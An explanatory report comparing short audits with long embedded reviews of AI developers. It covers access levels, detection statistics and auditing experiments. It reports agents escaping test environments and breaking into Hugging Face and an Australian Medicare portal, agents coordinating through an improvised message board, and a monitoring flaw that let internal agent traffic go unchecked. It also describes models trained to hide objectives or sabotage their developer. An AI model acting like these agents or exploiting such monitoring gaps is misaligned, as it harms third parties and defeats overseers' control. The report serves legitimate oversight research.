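# Long Embedded Reviews and Short Audits: Which Finds Failures in Deployed AI Systems?

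## What distinguishes a short audit from a long embedded review?

Independent review of AI is the examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, by people who do not work for that organisation. Developers, the companies that train AI models, also test their own products, but they have a stake in the result and keep much of the evidence confidential. Independent review takes two main forms. In a short audit, reviewers examine a fixed set of questions within days or weeks, often off-site, by querying the model through an interface or reading documents. In an embedded review, they work inside the organisation with access close to an employee's. Some embedded reviews are as brief as an audit, but a long one lasts for months or has no end date. Its supporters expect it to catch failures in deployments that a short audit would miss. A deployment is a setting in which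 an AI system is in real use, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool or a developer whose engineers let the company's own models write code.

In a typical short audit, a developer might give an outside team two weeks with a nearly finished model through an API, which lets the team's programs send requests to the model. The team sets the model its own tasks, keeps transcripts of what the model was asked, what it wrote and what actions it took, scores them and writes up the result. Then the access ends. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered topics ranging from deception to planning laboratory work. Some short audits involve no testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, also counts reviews in which outsiders check whether a developer's tests measure what they claim to measure, or whether its safety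 conclusions follow from the evidence. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report by the developer Anthropic.

In a long embedded review, a team might have desks in the developer's offices, company laptops and access to the internal logs for a year. Its members could ask the engineer who wrote a monitoring program why it skips certain traffic, then check months later whether the repair still works. The nearest real case began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. By late November that team had been there for about six weeks, which is too short to count as evidence about long reviews.

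### How the question became pressing in 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the institute GovAI, dates the first embedded review of a developer's internal systems to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. Before that, outside testers had mostly worked through APIs and could not see the systems that developers run internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Weaknesses in the developers' containment and monitoring had let the models out, and no outsider had examined those systems in any depth.

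On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to hosting an external review team with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day by pledging employee-level access for independent evaluators. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser than Altman's because an external auditor need not work inside the company or see what its staff see.

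Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had made the agreements at all, but pointed out that it had tied them to the accord and had not mentioned Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

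### Length, access and presence

"Embedded" describes at least three properties of a review: the length of the stay, the depth of access (which models, logs, code, documents and staff reviewers may see and test), and physical presence in the building. Much of the dispute over these agreements comes from treating the three as one. They usually change together, because a company that invites people in for a year will also give them laptops and log-ins. So when a resident team finds a fault that a two-week test missed, the extra months may have played no part in finding it.

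In METR's March pilot, the evaluator needed access rather than a long stay to find a flaw. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify the traffic of internal AI agents, so the monitoring would probably never check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One person found it in at most three weeks. Questioning the model through an API for a year would hardly have revealed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

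The reverse combination also exists. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlines a six-week stay on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. Transluce states that this is not employee-like access. The table compares these cases with the two standard ones and a hypothetical one.

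| Arrangement | Length | Access | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a new model through an API | two weeks | the model's outputs | none |
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, March 2026 | three weeks | part of the internal monitoring systems | on site |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | six weeks | selected models, evaluations and transcripts | on site |
| Remote review of logs (hypothetical) | one year | complete logs, no code or staff | none |
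| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | ongoing | close to an employee's | on site |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI falls between a short audit and a long embedded review. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces a four-month stay under "scoped rules of access". *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it chooses which staff the assessors can speak to. If Apollo finds little, readers will not know whether the stay was too short or the access rules were too strict.

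Deep access can also last for months without a resident team. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed employees and worked with internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called this work separate from the embedded evaluators, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The assessment examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, so it gives little evidence on whether longer reviews find more failures.

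It is hard to say how much being on site matters by itself. Charnock and colleagues grant that embedded reviewers could in theory work remotely with the access of a remote employee. They prefer on-site work because it gives reviewers more context and quicker answers from staff, and because a company can guard sensitive material better in a locked room than over the internet. They also name deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of embedding reviewers, which makes being on site largely a means of getting access. It also affects what employees disclose. They may tell a visitor informally what they would not put in writing, but they may also censor themselves or move a delicate conversation to a channel the visitor cannot read.

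### Fixed, flexible and continuous reviews

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three durations for an embedded review.

A fixed-duration review ends on an agreed date. Both sides can plan staff, supervision and workspace around that date, which may make a developer more willing to agree to the review. But the parties must choose the length before the reviewers understand the systems. The reviewers may run out of time, or drop an unexpected lead because following it would delay the planned work. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there, because OpenAI agreed to two further visits to settle open questions.

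A flexible-duration review ends when the reviewers meet criteria that both sides set beforehand, such as completing a list of tests or answering each question to an agreed level of confidence. This leaves time to fix a faulty test and run it again. But costs are harder to predict, and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. They can limit the commitment by capping the review's total length.

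Either design leaves a period afterwards with no independent oversight, a gap that a continuous review removes. Reviewers who stay learn the developer's systems once instead of at every visit, can start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract, and can check whether a fix still works after the next software change. But the developer must host them indefinitely, the evaluating organisation must commit staff it could use elsewhere, and working closely with the developer for so long may make the reviewers less independent.

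The authors recommend continuous reviews with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and regard flexible reviews at regular intervals as a stopgap. They argue that developers change models, permissions and monitoring so often that any single finding soon becomes outdated. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from two brief pilots and from practice in other industries. They had no long review of an AI developer to compare with a short one.

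A series of short reviews falls between a single audit and a long embedded review. These reviews can follow a calendar, respond to a trigger such as a new model or a serious incident, or come unannounced. Scheduled visits let reviewers compare one visit with the next, but they also give the developer time to tidy up. Triggered reviews examine the system at moments of change, provided that the developer reports the triggers honestly. Four one-week visits spread over a year cover a long period without a long stay, so it is often fairer to compare an embedded review with repeated audits than with a single one.

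### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can trust reviewers' conclusions, which the length of their stay does not show. The levels rise as auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company.

The authors regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information the company supplies and draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. They can find that a model gives dangerous help when tested, but they are likely to miss a danger if the company has left out relevant records or if the danger comes from how its staff use the model.

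AAL-2 audits use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and cover risks across the whole company. Auditors at this level may notice where daily practice differs from written procedure. The authors set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 audits make fewer assumptions and examine systems and processes more broadly, but a company that set out to deceive its auditors might still succeed. Only at AAL-4 can auditors rule out deception serious enough to alter their conclusions. In January 2026 the authors judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically or organisationally feasible.

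A review does not move up this scale just by lasting longer. A team that spends a year reading only the files a company chooses to share still depends on the company's word. Time does affect whether a finding stays true. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer alters the model or the surrounding software, or as users change their habits. They therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. They propose periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring for things that change fast. Under this approach, software could do some of the monitoring that a resident team would otherwise do.

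### The failures at issue

Whether a longer review helps depends largely on the type of failure. If an AI agent deletes the wrong file once in fifty thousand tasks, a test of a thousand tasks will very probably miss it. Finding a failure this rare depends on how many tasks the reviewers examine, and a one-week visit with complete logs may cover more tasks than months of sampling by hand.

Other failures build up slowly. Staff who approve an agent's requests may spend slightly less time on each one, so that each week looks like the last and only a comparison across months shows the decline. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of safety documents captures one point in time and may miss such degradation. Reviewers can compare across months by staying, returning, or reading any old records the company has kept. The time between a failure's start and its discovery is called the detection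 delay, and it can be long for a slow failure even if nobody is careless on any particular day.

Some failures depend on the local set-up, such as the one involving an environment variable at Anthropic. The same model on another company's systems would not have had that flaw. Reviewers need to see the actual installation because a copy built for outsiders may differ in the detail that causes the failure.

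Time matters most clearly when a change to the system introduces a failure. If a developer gives its agents a new tool in March, an audit that ended in February cannot have found the failures that the tool makes possible. Someone has to review the system again after the change, either an embedded reviewer or an auditor called back because of it.

The last kind is the cross-deployment pattern, a failure or a common cause of several failures that becomes visible only when someone compares records from different deployments. Charnock and colleagues trace Anthropic's three incidents to misconfigured test environments, and cite an August 2026 report that a misconfigured environment had let a Meta model reach the internet and compromise another company's systems. Any one of these incidents could pass for an isolated mistake, but together they suggest a weakness in how developers build such tests.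 A team inside a single company sees only that company's part of the pattern, however long it stays. METR's staff at Anthropic see only some of that part, because their access excludes customer data, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

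## How much does more time raise the chance of seeing a failure?

A review can miss a rare failure because the failure never occurs in the records the reviewers examine, or because it occurs there and nobody recognises it. One formula covers both. Let p be the share of interactions in which the system fails, s the chance that reviewers recognise a failure when they come across it, and n the number of records they examine. Each record has a chance of ps of giving them a recognised failure, and a chance of 1 − ps of giving them none. If the records are independent of one another, the chance that all n give them none is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

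1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Suppose an AI agent fails in 1 of 100,000 interactions. An audit team that runs 2,000 realistic tests and never overlooks a failure has about a 2% chance of seeing one. Reviewers with a million logged interactions cannot read them all, so they use a grader, an AI model that screens transcripts. If the grader catches 60% of failures, it should flag about six of the roughly ten in the log, and the chance that it flags at least one is over 99%. The grader is worse than the audit team at recognising a failure, but it is more likely to find one because it examines 500 times as many records.

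### Rare failures and the number of records

The length of the review matters only when reviewers have to wait for records to accumulate, because the formula does not include it. In a deployment with 10,000 interactions a day, a team that starts without past logs and screens live traffic for two weeks covers 140,000 records and has a 57% chance of seeing the failure with the same grader. After 100 days it has covered a million records, and the chance is over 99%. A two-week audit that receives the previous 100 days of logs has the same million records and the same chance. Much of the apparent advantage of a long embedded review therefore comes from access to records, which a developer could also give short-term auditors by sharing its logs. Pooling logs from several deployments would also raise n. Waiting is unavoidable only when the deployment is new or its operator has kept no records.

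Seeing a failure once is easier than measuring how often it happens. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events in AI systems, estimates that plain random testing needs about 100/p samples to measure the rate of a failure with probability p. For the 1-in-100,000 failure in this example, that is ten million samples, which would yield about 100 failures and estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. The paper instead splits a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, each with a chance of about 1 in 10. The example failure then takes five steps, each of which needs only a modest sample.

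Testers can also learn more from each test. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this gap by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a chance of 1 in 1,000 will nearly always pass a single test, but it is a real risk if thousands of people send similar queries. If the queries in a deployment have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with perfect recognition and a separate failure rate for each query.

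Much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, so the method forecasts how bad the worst one will be in a larger set. It turns each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. This is true of one of the three distributions that extreme values tend towards under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the set-ups in which they forecast the worst query, 72% of forecasts came that close and 34% were too low. A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test set. The method also assumes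 that people will use the model much as the testers did. Data from a beta test can help, but Jones and colleagues note that such data do not cover later shifts in use.

Other methods make the failure more common, count it, and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them by how likely the real model would have been to give them. It estimates probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Direct testing with 500 samples would produce such a failure only about one time in twenty. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training. They use the difference to raise the failure rate, measure the raised rate, and extrapolate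 back to the real model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan, they estimate rates of about 1 in 100,000 for versions of one small model, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They use its internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are likely to end in failure, and shift their sampling towards those.

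A two-week team could use any of these methods if the developer gave it the model's probabilities, its internal activity or an unsafe version, but not if it saw only the model's answers. The methods also measure only the model, so they would not have found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring software that METR discovered in March 2026.

### False alarms and clean results

The grader in the example will also flag harmless records. If it flags 0.1% of them, a million records produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the six real cases, so only 1 flag in 168 is genuine. At five minutes a flag, one person needs about 84 hours, or two working weeks, to sort them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want audit reports to state how often the auditor raises false flags as well as what it can detect, wherever someone has measured this.

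People who sort the flags make mistakes too. If they dismiss a third of the real cases, the chance of recognition falls from 60% to 40%. A flag can also reach the right people without leading them to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

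Long familiarity with a system might help reviewers recognise such signs. If a newcomer already recognises a failure 60% of the time, perfect recognition would increase the expected number of finds by only two-thirds, whereas reviewing ten times as many records would multiply it by ten. Familiarity matters far more for failures that a newcomer would almost never recognise, because a newcomer could read a huge log and find almost none of them. However, METR's evaluator found a flaw of that kind within three weeks, so learning a system well enough to recognise such flaws does not always take months.

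A review that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate were p, the chance of n clean tests in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n clean tests, reviewers can put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 667, which is 150 times the failure rate in the example. If reviewers recognise only a share s of failures, the limit rises to 3/(sn).

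The rule is common in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues, who urged doctors to report an upper limit for complications that had not yet occurred. Auditors who test for many kinds of failure at once need higher limits, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among 20 kinds of failure doubles each limit to about 6/n.

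In October 2026, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If the search covered 300 million independent transcripts and would have caught every breach, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 million on the breach rate. If it would have caught only 1 breach in 100, the limit is 1 in a million. Anthropic could find out which assumption is closer by hiding known breaches among the transcripts and running the search again.

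### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Time enters the calculation directly when the question is how soon reviewers find a failure. Suppose auditors visit every T months, and each visit catches an existing failure with probability q, regardless of what happened on earlier visits. A failure that starts at a random moment waits T/2 months on average for the next visit. It takes 1/q visits on average to catch it, so it survives 1/q − 1 visits before that, and each of these adds T months. The mean detection delay is

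T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

If audits are yearly and each has a 50% chance of catching a failure, the mean delay before it is caught is 18 months. A failure that lasts only one month has about a 4% chance of being caught, because it coincides with an audit 1 time in 12 and the audit then catches it half the time. The table gives the same figures for other schedules.

| Schedule | Chance that one review catches the fault | Mean delay for a lasting fault | Chance of catching a one-month fault |
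|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 50% | 18 months | 4% |
| Yearly | 100% | 6 months | 8% |
| Quarterly | 50% | 4.5 months | 17% |
| Monthly | 50% | 1.5 months | 50% |
| Weekly | 5% | 4.5 months | 20% |

Quarterly audits that each catch half of all faults find a lasting fault sooner, on average, than a yearly audit that catches every fault. A resident reviewer who checks weekly, with a 5% chance of finding the fault each time, finds it as quickly on average as the quarterly auditors. These comparisons assume that each check is independent of the others. A resident who looks at the same dashboard every week may keep missing a fault for the same reason. The assumption is safer when a different team does each check.

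The last column also assumes that auditors examine only the system's behavior during their visit. If they also search the past year's logs, they can find traces of a fault that has already ended, and the yearly audit's chance rises from 4% to the full 50%. They may still find the fault many months late.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most of what followed can be dated from documents the government later tabled in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) it got into the Medicare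 portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics on healthcare use and, according to Australia's defence minister, no individual claims or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Detection therefore took up to eight weeks. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian government, emailing a public address for security tips on 10 September. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare opened the email the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

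The Australian government had not noticed the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and has since extended its review back to November 2025.

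The evidence was in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone searched them. An outside team testing a public model through an API would not have seen it, because the agent was internal and the breach happened during an internal evaluation. A resident reviewer with access to the logs might have searched them earlier, but so might OpenAI's own staff. Automatic monitoring may have shortened the delay more than any resident reviewer could. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unintended ways. KBC reports that he credited this with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, though this is a single case and the account is the company's own.

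### What only elapsed time supplies

An audit of old logs cannot find failures that start later. In November 2025 OpenAI split one large internal service into several smaller ones, and a wrong environment variable on one of them caused the company to lose some of the audit logs for its API platform. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in log entries. It learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident on 19 February 2026. An audit in October 2025 would have been too early to find the fault, but one in December could have found it.

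Slow drift takes time to become large enough to measure. If the time staff spend approving an agent's requests falls by 2% each week, it will be down about 4% after two weeks, which ordinary variation can easily hide, and about 40% after six months. If the company has kept no record of approval times, someone has to start one and wait.

Checking a repair also takes time, because only records from after the repair count. By the rule of three, reviewers need 300,000 clean records to put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000, or 500,000 if their grader catches only 60% of failures. At 10,000 interactions a day, collecting them takes 30 or 50 days. A two-week audit that finds a fault in its first week ends before reviewers have enough records to tell whether the repair worked. The auditors could return two months later to check, which would take far less effort than staying.

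### Where the formulas fail

The formulas treat each record as an independent chance to see a failure, but records from AI agents often are not independent. Suppose one bad early decision spoils the rest of a task, so that failures come in whole runs of 100 records. A million records then amount to only 10,000 independent runs. If the overall failure rate is still 1 in 100,000, the chance that the log contains any failed run is about 10%, compared with the earlier figure of over 99%. A better grader cannot help, because most such logs contain no failures. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, can also pass a failure from one run to the next.

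Logs may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a record can be authentic and still cover only part of what happened. They describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have stopped reading partway. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it leaves out. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard in a system for counting rare records in large collections. The system gives no estimate if more than 20% of the sampled documents are too long for its classifier. AI reviewers could use a similar rule, since the longest transcripts may be the ones in which an agent went wrong.

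The formulas help least with failures that nobody thought to look for. For these, s is zero, so the chance of seeing the failure is zero whatever the value of n. Statisticians can still estimate how much remains unseen with the Good–Turing method (1953), which uses the number of kinds of event seen exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, many others have probably just missed appearing. Suppose reviewers sort 10,000 transcripts by kind of behaviour and 20 kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

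*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this idea to estimate how much of a system's real use falls in situations that the test data barely covered. The classic estimate assumes that reviewers fixed the number of tests beforehand. In a continuous review, a team that checks the figure every week and stops when it looks low enough will often stop too soon. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimate that stays valid whenever the team decides to stop. Both approaches depend on reviewers noticing that a transcript is unlike the others. If a harmful action looks like routine work, they will classify it as routine and the estimate will not change.

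### How to compare the two approaches fairly

A fair trial would vary time and access separately. Some teams would get two weeks and others six months, and half of each group would get full logs while the other half worked through an API. The organisers could also vary whether teams work on site. All teams should have the same total working hours, or the longer review may do better just because it used more labour.

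The organisers need to know which failures exist to score the teams, so they can plant some, much as researchers have trained hidden goals into models to test auditors. They can measure what share of the planted failures each team catches, how long it takes and how many false alarms it raises. Some failures should begin partway through the trial, last only a month or grow slowly, because a long review ought to catch these. The organisers should also compare the long review with several short audits spread over the same period.

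*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) shows how such scoring works on a small scale. It tested three AI models on six known software bugs, with three attempts at each bug, for 18 attempts per model. An attempt counted only if the model identified the bug's location, its cause, how an attacker could trigger it and what damage was plausible. People judged the attempts because keyword matching could not reliably tell the target bug from other bugs in the same file. GPT-5.5 found the target bug in five attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 produced the most candidate bugs, 21, so counting reported problems would have ranked it first even though it found none of the target bugs.

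Six planted failures would be too few to compare reviews. Each approach needs about 90 to tell a catch rate of 70% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each also needs several teams, because one gifted team could make either approach look good. Even then, planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of failures without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers adopted it for code inspections, an application that *Context Engineering* (2026) credits to Eick and colleagues. Suppose one team finds 20 failures in an AI system, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to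 catch about half of all failures. If its 15 finds are half of the total, the total is 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15/10. Together the teams found 25 different failures, so both missed about five.

This works only if the teams' finds are independent, meaning that a failure found by one team is as likely as any other to be on the other team's list. Usually some failures are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 20 easy failures, of which each team catches 80%, and 40 hard ones, of which each catches 10%. Each team finds about 20 failures and about 13 are on both lists, so the estimated total is about 30, when the true total is 60. If the teams divide the work, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high.

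Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people wrote independently from one specification. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. If two reviewers each miss half of all failures, both miss 25% of them when their misses are independent and 37.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reviewers is worth no more than two independent ones. An embedded team and an audit team could easily have this problem if they screen transcripts with the same AI grader.

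More complex versions of the method relax the assumption. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models in which bugs can differ in how easy they are to find, testers can differ in skill, or both. These models need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, so one embedded team and one audit team would not be enough. Planting known failures provides a check on the estimate. In the example with 30 failures, capture–recapture implies that the two teams together missed about 17%. If they missed 40% of the planted failures, the true total is probably well above 30.

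## What do short audits find, and what do they miss?

Short audits are good at finding failures that a model shows openly in situations the auditors thought to test. In the best-documented cases of failures they missed, another month of the same testing would not have helped, because the tests left out the situation that mattered or the auditors could see only the finished model.

### How a short audit proceeds

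Auditors and the system's owner first agree on what the auditors may test, how long they have and what they may publish. The owner usually has more bargaining power. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a law school whose licence for a new AI tool would have forbidden any "test or review" of the product. The clause was removed only after last-minute negotiations. Developers also control the timetable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade says that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model to fit five business days, but then received only four. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted,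 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The developer then hands over a version of the model, a set of documents, or both. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access to a model into four levels. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets auditors check whether the model leaks its training data. De facto white-box access lets them run any procedure on the model but not copy it, while white-box access is complete.

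Reviews of documents also vary in depth. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of its own staff's critique, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence so readers would know which ones they could not check.

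Testing usually begins with fixed sets of questions that a program can score. Many auditors now add an AI agent that holds hundreds or thousands of conversations with the system and flags the odd ones. People read the flagged transcripts and follow up by hand, such as by changing one detail of a scenario to see whether the system still misbehaves. If the developer claims that a filter blocks requests for help with weapons, the auditors might rerun a sample of such requests themselves.

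Finally, the auditors write a report. Some auditors publish theirs in full, but often the only public record is a passage in the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. NPR found that these passages can contain little about how the auditors reached their results.

### What speaks for a short audit

Auditors can rerun a fixed test on the next version of a model or on a competitor's model. Anthropic once used its automated agent to test OpenAI's public models in thousands of simulated conversations. OpenAI's o3 was often comparable to or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests, though it refused requests somewhat more often. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so this was not an independent audit, but it shows how easily an outsider can apply one test to several companies' products. A team that spends a year learning one developer's systems will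 find it harder to tell whether a fault in them is unusual.

Outsiders also bring different habits and specialist knowledge. A biologist who has never seen the developer's test suite may try something its authors never considered. Charnock and colleagues note that testing a finished model requires only API access, so the developer has little to arrange.

Short tests can also support fairly broad conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluations have given "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. He also warned that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the settings tested. Both statements can be true because many teams have looked for long-term scheming in many settings, while a single audit covers only a few.

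### Experiments with planted behaviours

To learn how often auditors succeed, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask people who do not know the flaw to find it. In the best-known experiment, from March 2025, researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model would do whatever it believed these programs favoured, and it concealed this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

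This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective in a limited investigation, but four teams and one model are too small a sample to tell us much about how often they would. Human teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later experiments used AI agents instead. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

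*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent examined five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and the audit identified all three without flagging either of the harmless ones. These saboteurs had no training in concealment, which makes them much easier to catch than the model of March 2025. The sample is also tiny, and a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

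The most detailed figures come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters are public. One behaviour was secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

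An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Every run had the same token limit, so differences in success rates between the sets of tools show what access and technique contributed.

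| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Access to internals | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | no | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The model continues many different openings as plain text | no | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The model writes the user's side of many conversations | no | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The model continues answers whose first words the auditor chose | no | 51.6% |
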